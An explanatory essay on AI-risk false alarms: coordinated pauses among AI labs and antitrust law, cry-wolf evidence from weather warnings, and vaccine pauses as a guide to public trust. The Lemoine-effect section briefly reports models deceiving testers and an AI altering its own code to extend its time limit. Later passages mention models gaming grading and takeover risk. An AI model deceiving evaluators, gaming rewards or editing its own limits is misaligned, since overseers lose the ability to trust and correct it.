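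Modest precautions take weeks and leave most of a lead intact, so the risk of falling behind competitors is a weak argument against them. It is a much stronger argument against a long halt by one company or country, especially if AI is already speeding up its own development.

### Holding back together

If every developer stops for the same length of time, a false alarm still means forgone benefits and lost revenue, but no developer gains on another. For this reason, companies that refuse to promise to pause alone have become more willing to discuss pausing together.

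Anthropic wrote on June 4 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change "who the front-runner is".

The idea spread over the summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these employees, some of them senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's wording.

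In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that limiting the rate of progress did not mean halting training, and argued that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

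*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators within about a day. Elon Musk, who runs another leading AI company, also agreed with Amodei. Agreement in principle was easier than in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

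Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why AI companies may not slow down even if they agree in principle to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A company would therefore want to race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so the companies would need penalties for breaking the agreement as well as a way to check compliance.

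Anthropic, by contrast, says it would stop once it knew that others had stopped. If that is true, it is in what economists call an assurance game, where each side cooperates once it can trust the other to do the same. Good verification might then be enough. But Anthropic also warns that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", since whoever continued could take the lead.

A pause would be difficult to verify. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the computers they need have many other uses. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could solve part of the problem. In Anthropic's version, they get desks, badges, company laptops and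 the right to publish what they find, but they can check only the companies that let them in.

The Internet Governance Project considers a global pause unworkable. It argues that even if countries could detect cheating, they could not enforce the agreement against a large state, and that a pause that did work would require surveillance of computing around the world. This is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one to a short slowdown among a few companies, where a cheater might gain only a few months.

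China is the hardest case, partly because an equal pause keeps every country in its current position. In the example above, if everyone stops, the developer keeps its full eight-month lead over the foreign rival. Amodei presents this as an advantage, but the country in second place has little reason to want it. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to stay permanently second, and that the United States would need to threaten it with throttling to get a mutual deal.

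### The antitrust dispute

Even American companies that trusted each other might not be able to legally agree on a pause. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh most agreements' benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example of per se violations. A court could easily see a joint pause that way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

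The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would all resume after meeting set safety standards. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is higher if each signs a contract with a shared auditor who can trigger the pauses, and higher still if the companies sign an agreement with one another. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

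Safety might not be an accepted defense in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe affecting people outside the industry. But a company that relied on this defense could spend years in court and, if it lost, pay three times the damages.

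About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Their evidence is public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The statements show that the companies wanted similar things, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to act on those wishes.

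Accounts of what the companies want also conflict. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

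Suspicion of leading companies that call for a slowdown is reasonable even if they are sincere. A joint slowdown keeps companies in their current order, so the leader avoids the main risk of restraint, which is being overtaken, while smaller rivals lose a chance to catch up. Karpf makes a similar point about Anthropic, which called for a slowdown while it was ahead. This doesn't show that the danger is invented, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies decide when a slowdown starts and ends.

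Some cooperation may be possible without a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead suggests that regulators publish guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of automatically condemning it. Europe has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for competitors who set joint standards covers sustainability.

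A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead called this the cleanest solution and said in June that it was the least likely in the near term. The law would also protect careful American companies from less careful domestic competitors. But foreign companies outside its reach could keep working, and every month of an unnecessary halt would still bring them a month closer to catching up.

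## Do warnings that do not come true cost their authors credibility?

A false alarm can do damage even if nobody restricts anything. If someone warns about an AI system that then proves harmless, fewer people may listen to them the next time. The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones were not followed by harm. It is named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy whose neighbors stopped coming when he called. If the effect is strong, every unnecessary warning about AI makes a later, necessary one less useful. People who see a danger then have a reason to keep quiet until they are sure, and by then it may be too late.

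### How many false alarms is a real one worth?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks people fear crying wolf far too much. The boy in the fable lied, but people now use the phrase for anyone who openly worried about something that turned out fine, even though such worry is often reasonable. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering a false alarm, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 in 100, even if there are up to 99 false alarms for every real one.

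A lookout who follows this rule will be wrong most of the time. If each alarm has a 5% chance of being real, ten in a row will all be false about 60% of the time. Grace therefore objects to the idea that a person gets only one chance to raise an alarm. When people asked her whether the AI safety movement cried wolf about some early GPT model, she was tempted to assure them that nobody had, but she thinks that answer concedes too much because it implies that even one such warning would have been shameful.

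The best objection to this argument is that it assumes the people who decide whether to answer would bear the loss if they stayed home, and often they wouldn't. To the shepherd, saving the flock may be worth 100 times the trouble of answering a call, but it may be worth only 10 times the trouble to his neighbors, who own fewer of the sheep. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, he is right to call, but they are right to stay home because answering is worthwhile for them only above 10%. If he keeps calling, they will stop coming even when there is a wolf, though nobody has lied or reasoned badly.

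A researcher who fears human extinction and a company that would lose a year's revenue will not agree on how many false alarms are acceptable. The researcher can still warn people despite that disagreement. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the neighbors' trouble is partly that the boy shouts "Wolf!" without giving the odds. If he shouted "one chance in twenty", each neighbor could weigh that against what he stood to lose, and those who stayed home would have no reason to call the boy a liar afterward.

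### How much credibility should a listener withdraw?

Quiet outcomes are still evidence about the person who gave the warning. Suppose there are two kinds of warner. The alarms of the better kind come true 5% of the time, and those of the worse kind 0.1% of the time. A listener who can't tell which kind a particular warner is starts from even odds. After n alarms in a row with no harm, the chance that this is the better warner is:

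0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

| Alarms in a row with no harm | Chance that this is the better warner | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55% |
| 1 | 49% | 2.49% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.95% |
| 30 | 18% | 0.99% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.33% |

One warning that does not come true should barely reduce its author's credibility, and ten should reduce it only a little. When a listener should stop responding depends on how bad the disaster would be compared with the response. If it would be 100 times as bad, the listener should stop after 30 false alarms, or after ten if it would be only 50 times as bad.

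An alarm that comes true affects a warner's credibility far more than a false one, because the better warner is 50 times as likely to produce it. If the eleventh alarm came true, the chance that this is the better warner would rise from 38% to 97%.

Confident warnings are much riskier for the person making them. If the better warner's alarms were supposed to come true 90% of the time, one alarm that did not come true would cut the listener's estimate from 50% to 9%. The example also treats each alarm as a separate test, but ten warnings about the same AI model, based on the same argument, are closer to one test than to ten.

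### What people do after false alarms

Most of the evidence on whether false alarms make people discount later warnings comes from weather warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, they found 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, with other factors held constant. False alarms affected casualties about as much as warning lead time did. The researchers concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

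Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest evidence that the cry-wolf effect can kill, but it is indirect. They counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that a statistical model misses.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behavior by asking people what they had done within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have sought information, protected their property or taken shelter. The researchers estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with roughly 18% lower odds of acting, but they urged significant caution about this result.

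About 65% of the people the researchers surveyed rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how frequent its residents thought false alarms were. If people don't know how often warnings fail, it is hard to see how the failures make them stop listening. They may be reacting to something they can't report, or the counties may differ in some other way.

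A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no effect. It combined four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with five years of county records. On average, 87% to 88% of the warnings in the participants' counties had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Neither the false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice the false ones.

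Research on storms and floods also finds little effect on behavior. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* examined 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, after a heavy rain warning in 2023. It found no significant difference in protective action between people who thought such warnings were often false and people who didn't.

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) describes interviews that she and Susan Cutter conducted less than two weeks after Fran, including 271 in two South Carolina towns. More people left for Fran (60%) than for Bertha (42%). But Fran was stronger, so the false alarm over Bertha could still have made some people less willing to leave. About three quarters of the residents made the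 same choice both times, and few of those who planned to stay for the next hurricane gave false alarms as the reason.

Only 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office, which gave the orders, as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a television network. Among people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on an official order. Dow calls this a significant loss of credibility for officials, but the study has no interviews from before Bertha, so it can't show that the false alarms caused the loss. People may keep protecting themselves from hurricanes but stop relying on the governor to tell them when to do so.

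In Carnation, a town whose emergency siren has repeatedly sounded false alarms, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she said waiting was probably the wrong decision. Waiting is tolerable if people have another source to check.

### What experiments add

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places, but experiments can. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which Joslyn supervised, gives detailed results for such an experiment with 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and an icy road without salt cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was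 at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students over 60 nights, using different thresholds for different groups.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

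A compliance score of 1.00 means that students acted the same with the advice as others had without it. The most cautious computer lost trust and influence, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. But the computer that gave the fewest false alarms had no influence, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. People can therefore stop listening to a source that warns too rarely as well as one that warns too often.

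Telling students the chance of freezing worked better than cutting false alarms. With the 20% threshold, adding the probability to the advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Raising the threshold to 30% to reduce false alarms made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. However, this was a fairly weak test of false alarms, because 53% of the advice to salt was wrong even from the computer with the fewest false alarms, compared with 68% from the one with the most.

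*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested a much larger difference in false alarm rates. Participants in the UK decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. In the first nine rounds, people given an accurate forecast saw false alarms about 13% of the time, while people given a forecast that exaggerated the danger saw them 48% of the time. Those who had seen more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. This effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast itself, and people still paid more when the stated probability was higher.

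Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, explain why stating the odds might help. Their participants chose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Some got a flat recommendation, some got the probability of the loss, and others got both or neither. Probabilities were better than flat recommendations at persuading people to depart from their usual choice, because flat recommendations sounded certain and people lost faith in them when they failed. Giving both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated did not substitute for giving the probabilities.

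### Weather warnings and AI warnings

Together, these studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but usually modest, and that people tolerate many more false alarms than the fable implies. Three differences make it unsafe to assume the same for AI.

A tornado warning gives a place and a time, so everyone soon knows whether it was right. Warnings about AI often have no date and may concern systems that don't exist yet. Forecasters also regain credibility when real tornadoes strike, as happened with the eleventh alarm in the example above. AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind the gravest warnings describe, so the people who give those warnings have had no chance to regain credibility this way.

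Sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour and protects the person who shelters, whereas halting an AI model can cost a company a lot of money and mainly protect other people. Companies and politicians who would bear that cost have a motive to treat earlier false alarms as proof that the next warning is false too.

The tornado survey finding that best applies to AI may be that people know little about how accurate past warnings were. Americans think tornado warnings are far more accurate than they are, which helps forecasters. AI researchers could lose credibility if people believe they have made many failed predictions, whether or not they have.

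### Did AI safety advocates make the failed predictions?

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at a conference in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because AI systems kept coming out without ending the world. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once thought the same of everything from trains to electricity.

A supporter of AI safety work then searched for these predictions and found little support for Guo's history. Some Victorian doctors thought rail travel could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers feared electric wires after several fatal accidents, but the supporter found no serious claim that either technology would end the world. None of the accusations about AI that they examined cited a specific failed prediction, and a public request for examples on Twitter didn't produce one either.

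Three famous warnings from 2023 can't be counted as having failed to come true, because none included a date for a catastrophe or a claim that the AI of the day was about to cause one. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that extinction was a risk worth taking seriously, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, called for a shutdown in *TIME*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did give a time frame that year. He expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043.

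The search did find some overreach. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ operations, including pausing any that could not be proved trustworthy. Developers had already released models above that level, and those models did not cause the harms the rules were meant to prevent. This was a proposal rather than a prediction, but if a government had adopted it, many of the resulting restrictions would have been false alarms.

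Exaggeration may be a more common fault than failed prediction. One researcher behind a laboratory experiment on deception in AI said that a popular account's post about it implied the model had tried to escape in the real world. Others thought the post was a fair summary.

This evidence is limited, since the person who looked for examples sympathized with the accused and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request for them, but it suggests that the charge is mostly wrong about the best-known warnings. However, their record is clean partly because so few of them could have failed. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster. That may be honest, because he thinks it could come suddenly at almost any time, but forecasters can't build a good record with predictions that can't be proved wrong.

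In 2023, some people who took AI risk seriously worried that the movement had succeeded too early. They feared that if no disaster had come by 2028, politicians who had spoken up would feel foolish just as the danger became acute. Others replied that the warnings would not look silly because AI would keep astonishing people. The second group seems to be right so far, since calls for a slowdown grew in 2026 and won support from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

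### Are companies' warnings marketing?

AI companies face a different charge, that they call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. Critics said this about GPT-2 in 2019 and about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that journalists mistook steady progress for a shock. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known software flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws. Newport considers Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a solid improvement and not a nightmare. He also cites a roundup by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, which included a researcher's observation that Mythos Preview's much-publicized attack on Firefox worked only with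 some common security features turned off.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Newport counts AISLE's test of small, cheap models twice, because the head of Hugging Face also described it. A reader pointed this out in a comment under the article and also noted the test's main weakness, that the researchers had shown the models where to look.

Newport concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. A discount is justified, because a company may make the same announcement whether or not it is true. Suppose a company would call a new model too dangerous to release 90% of the time if it were, and 45% of the time if it were not. A listener who started at even odds should then raise their estimate that the model is too dangerous to only 67%. If an outsider with nothing to sell were just as likely to warn of a real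 danger but raised a false alarm only 9% of the time, the same warning should raise the estimate to 91%.

The announcement deserves some weight because companies don't make such claims about just any model. Anthropic gave no such warning about Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI put no model before Astra at its Critical threshold. Withholding a model also means losing sales, although a company that lacks the computing power to serve customers loses fewer by waiting.

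Newport wrote within weeks of the announcement, when outsiders had little evidence, and he was right to ask for independent tests. Those tests later mostly supported Anthropic on the ability it feared most, exploiting flaws. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason to check the claim but not to reject it.

The charge that warnings about AI are advertising can still hurt people who have nothing to sell. If the public learns to treat "this AI is dangerous" as an advertisement, it may treat a university researcher's warning the same way.

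### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alarms about AI usually follow this pattern. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern first, and too early. Others correctly dismiss it because the technology does not yet justify it. By the time the technology does, they have come to see the concern as silly, and nobody can easily raise it again.

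When warnings about AI do not come true, people can stop taking the subject seriously, whoever raises it, whereas in the cry-wolf effect they stop believing one person. A careful scientist with new evidence could therefore be ignored because of someone else's mistake. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes several signs that people once expected to cause alarm but that caused little. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived their testers, and an AI system built for research tried to change its own code to get more time for its task. These systems were too weak to do much harm, so each incident was easy to dismiss. According to the book's website, there may never be an event blatant enough to change people's minds.

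A listener who reasoned well would not dismiss later warnings just because an earlier one was wrong. Lemoine's mistake about LaMDA is evidence about his judgment and about LaMDA, but it is very weak evidence about a far more capable system built years later. People do confuse "not yet" with "never", though, probably most often about consciousness.

Early alarms do not always lead people to dismiss later ones. GPT-2's restriction drew ridicule, but governments and companies took Mythos Preview seriously seven years later. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because of deception, which researchers had been finding in AI models for years. The early alarms may even have helped by giving people tests and policies to use later. However, experts inside companies made these decisions, and the general public may be quicker to dismiss a subject for good. Nobody has measured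 the Lemoine effect in either group.

### Probabilities, dates and scores

Stating a probability is the best supported of the possible remedies. It made advice more persuasive in the road-salting experiment. It also answers the objection about the shepherd's neighbors, because listeners with different stakes can each decide for themselves.

Giving people probabilities can make them less likely to take precautions when the danger is rare and extreme, as many people think an AI catastrophe would be. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 students faced one night with a 10% to 31% chance of exceptional cold. A special salt treatment was worth paying for when that chance was at least 17%. Of the students who saw the probability, 19% used the treatment, compared with 55% of those who saw just the expected temperature. Even when the chance was 31%, only 29% of those who saw the probability used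 it.

A third group was told how many times greater the odds of such cold were than on a typical winter night, for example 13.5 times, and 70% of them took the precaution. But this wording also led 41% to take the precaution when the chance was only 10% and it was a waste. Warnings of an AI takeover could not use this wording anyway, because there is no typical year to compare with. Bolton and Katok's combination of a probability and a recommendation seems more promising. A warner could say, for example, that there is "a 10% chance, which is high enough to justify delaying this model".

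Readers can check a warning if it has a date. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This warning is bolder than most because it has a deadline, November 2029.

Christiano warned of a high risk of AI takeover by the end of 2029, but he did not predict that one would happen. Critics may still say he was wrong if there is no takeover by then. However, a risk of something terrible can be high even when its probability is well below 50%, and the absence of a takeover is compatible with any probability short of certainty. The warning also doesn't commit him to the view that AI will be safe after 2029. And if governments sharply slowed AI development in 2027, perhaps because of warnings like his, we would learn little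 from the absence of a takeover about what would have happened without the slowdown.

Christiano can't say in 2030 that his warning was about the distant future. If it doesn't come true, he should lose some credibility compared with someone who thought the risk was tiny, but how much depends on what he meant by "high". Consider a listener who starts from even odds between Christiano and a skeptic who put the risk at 1%. If Christiano meant 20%, three years without what he warned of should lower the listener's confidence in him from 50% to about 45%. If he meant 60%, it should fall to about 29%. Because he gave no number, his supporters can later claim he meant 20% and his critics can claim he meant 60%.

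Repeating a warning would test it more severely. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% risk for each three-year period and nothing happened for five periods in a row. That would happen about a third of the time even if the estimates were correct. At 50% per period, it would happen only 3% of the time, so it would count much more heavily against the forecaster.

Grace's remedy is to keep track records of people's predictions and score them. A standard method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no takeover, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. If there is one, and people survive to score the forecasts, the 20% forecast scores 0.64 and the 1% forecast scores 0.98.

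A single forecast is a poor test of a forecaster's skill, and judging forecasters only on catastrophes would take far too long. In the example of the two warners, a listener needs to hear 59 warnings that do not come true to be 95% confident that they come from the worse warner, and nobody will issue that many separate warnings of an AI takeover and wait for the results.

A practical way to judge people who warn of an AI takeover is to score their predictions about smaller events that should come first. Christiano, for example, worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He and people who think he is wrong could each predict how often new models will cheat on particular tests next year. A good record would be a better reason to listen to him than his reputation or confidence, though it would not prove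 that he is right about a takeover.

Scoring should also cover people who say there is nothing to worry about. Scoring only alarms gives the best possible record to someone who never raises one. The road-salting computer with the fewest false alarms, for example, missed most of the freezing nights.

People who issue a warning can also explain it afterward. In June 2026, hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, left their homes because huge waves were forecast, but the waves did little damage. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) write in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that people generally keep responding to warnings if they understand the reasons for them. They recommend a public review after each emergency, as California already requires, and want local communities to help decide in advance what should trigger a warning. An AI company that lifts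 a restriction could likewise publish what harm it had feared, how likely it had thought that harm was, and what its tests found.

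## Do unnecessary restrictions erode public trust?

Even without a public warning, a restriction can change how much people trust a technology, the company that makes it, and the regulator that oversees it. Trust in one may rise while trust in another falls. Suppose customers learn that an engineer must now approve every change that Linden makes to the grid. Some may decide that AI is too dangerous for the job, but trust the regulator more for having paid attention. If Linden was harmless, their new fear of it is a mistake, and they may keep resisting a useful system after the rule ends.

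The closest measurements of this effect on trust come from medicine. In the spring of 2021, health authorities in Europe and the United States briefly stopped using two COVID-19 vaccines while researchers were already surveying the public about vaccination. The authorities acted on reports of harm, which a regulator that restricts AI based on its capabilities alone would not have. The pauses were also not complete false alarms, because the vaccines probably caused rare blood clots. But for most people waiting for a dose, the vaccine would have done more good than harm, so the pauses resemble a restriction that most users did not need.

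### The AstraZeneca pause

In mid-March 2021, most European Union countries stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots. On March 18 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of those countries soon resumed using it.

In *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021) found a clear drop in people's willingness to be vaccinated. They asked people in eight countries whether they would follow official advice to get an approved COVID-19 vaccine. Agreement was 8 percentage points lower after March 10, the day before the first countries suspended the vaccine entirely. It fell by 11 points in the five countries that suspended the vaccine and hardly changed in the three that did not. However, the baseline is a single day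 with only about 70 respondents in each country.

*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample, 35,390 people recruited online in 28 countries, and estimated that the suspensions raised the share of people unlikely to get vaccinated by 5 to 7 points. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) tracked European opinion week by week and found a rise of 4 points that mostly disappeared after a week. People with little trust in science accounted for the rise, while those with high trust hardly changed their minds.

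Other studies found no clear drop. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) surveyed the same Danes twice and found that 89.3% were willing to be vaccinated before the reports of clots and 89.2% afterward. In *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, Jain and Lorgelly (2022) compared actual vaccinations in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and nine that didn't. First doses were 0.5% lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

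Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The Danish researchers compared February with late March, but Petersen and colleagues point out that willingness had been rising until March 10. If it rose by five points and then fell by five, surveys before the rise and after the fall would show no change. Willingness also partly recovered by April, so a later survey would miss some of the fall.

The wording of the questions mattered too. The Danish survey used a yes-or-no question, whereas Petersen and colleagues counted people as accepting only if they agreed with a statement, and treated "don't know" as a refusal. Someone who became less sure could therefore stop counting as accepting in their survey but still say yes in the Danish one. Petersen and colleagues mention a second Danish survey, also with a yes-or-no question, that found no drop from day to day.

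Changes in willingness also don't translate directly into vaccinations. Doses were scarce in Europe in early 2021, so if one person hesitated, the next in line could take the dose. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but that may not fully remove this problem. People in countries that didn't pause heard about the pauses elsewhere, which could have made the two groups look more alike.

The most likely explanation of all these results is that some people became less willing to be vaccinated for a few weeks, with little lasting effect on how many got vaccinated. The AstraZeneca vaccine's reputation suffered more. Danes rated its safety at 5.35 out of 10 after the reports, against 8.26 for Pfizer's, although there was no earlier rating to compare. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, surveyed the Dutch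 public before and after the pause there. General willingness to be vaccinated did not change significantly, but trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. After the pause, people were 0.7 points less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general.

Ending a pause may restore some of the lost trust. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey shortly before the EU regulator's announcement with those who answered shortly after. It estimated that the announcement, together with the return of the vaccine, raised willingness to be vaccinated by almost 50 points (95% confidence interval 21 to 83). The main estimate rests on about 130 people, and a jump that large is hard to believe. Still,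 it makes sense that people would be reassured when an independent body explained why the pause was over.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

US authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13, 2021, after six cases of blood clots, and lifted the pause ten days later. At about the same time, average daily COVID-19 vaccine doses fell by 13% in a week, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million, according to figures cited by Advisory Board (2021), a health care research company.

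In *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Kohler (2022) modeled how vaccination would have continued without the pause and estimated that 11 million more Americans would have been vaccinated by mid-June. If this is right, the loss of trust may have done more harm than the side effect. The missing vaccinations could have led to as many as 500 deaths from COVID-19, far more than the pause is likely to have prevented from clots.

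The estimate depends on how quickly vaccinations would have slowed without the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (2021) found no evidence that the pause changed people's intentions, and suggests that vaccinations slowed because most people who wanted a vaccine already had one. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that when researchers questioned 1,143 unvaccinated people again during the pause, their attitudes had barely changed and were, if anything, slightly more favorable.

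*Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports no significant change in the trend of hesitancy among US adults. But people who were already hesitant became more worried about whether the vaccines were safe and effective. On balance, the evidence suggests that any loss was smaller than 11 million vaccinations.

In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 34,284 US adults after the pause and asked separately about trust in the vaccines and trust in the system that monitors their safety. Given a short description of the problem, about 34% said it made them trust the safety system more, and 40% said it made no difference. The answers depended heavily on whether people trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC),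 the US public health agency.

| Reaction to the information about the pause | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the safety system more | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Trusted the safety system less | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More willing to get a different COVID-19 vaccine (unvaccinated people only) | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to get a different COVID-19 vaccine (unvaccinated people only) | 22.4% | 63.8% |

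The pause reassured people who trusted the authorities and alarmed people who didn't. Overall, 43% of the unvaccinated said they had become less willing to take even the vaccines that the pause didn't affect, but hesitancy stopped rising once the pause ended. These self-reports probably exaggerate how many minds the pause changed, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them and some respondents may have been expressing a distrust they already felt.

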